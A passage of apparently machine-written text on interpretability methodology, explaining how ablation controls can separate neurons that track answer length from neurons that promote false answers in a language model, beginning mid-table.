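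|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes false answers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Helps write long answers | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Helps write any answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Judging by the last two columns, the length neuron matters four times as much for false answers as for true ones. Comparing it with random neurons would not show that it is a length neuron, because most random neurons do not contribute to writing long answers.

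A researcher can distinguish a length neuron from one that promotes false answers by zeroing each and comparing the effects on true and false answers of the same length. Zeroing the length neuron affects both equally, while zeroing the neuron that promotes false answers affects only the false ones. The researcher should also zero random neurons, to rule out the possibility that ablation generally disturbs one kind of answer more easily than the other.

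The best questions for this test are the ones Gao and colleagues discarded, which the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. For each question, the researcher can pair a true answer with a false one of the same length. The question's type and the rarity of its subject are then identical within each pair. The false answer might still contain a rarer name than the true one, so she would have to match the rarity of names separately.

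If zeroing a neuron has no effect in this test, similar neurons may have compensated for its loss. The researcher can check this by removing the whole group of correlated neurons and comparing the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes a different control, removing unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Its researchers have not yet run this control, which would show whether the selected neurons matter more than their close substitutes. It could not show whether the group responds to falsehood or to length, because neurons that all respond to length would also correlate with one another.
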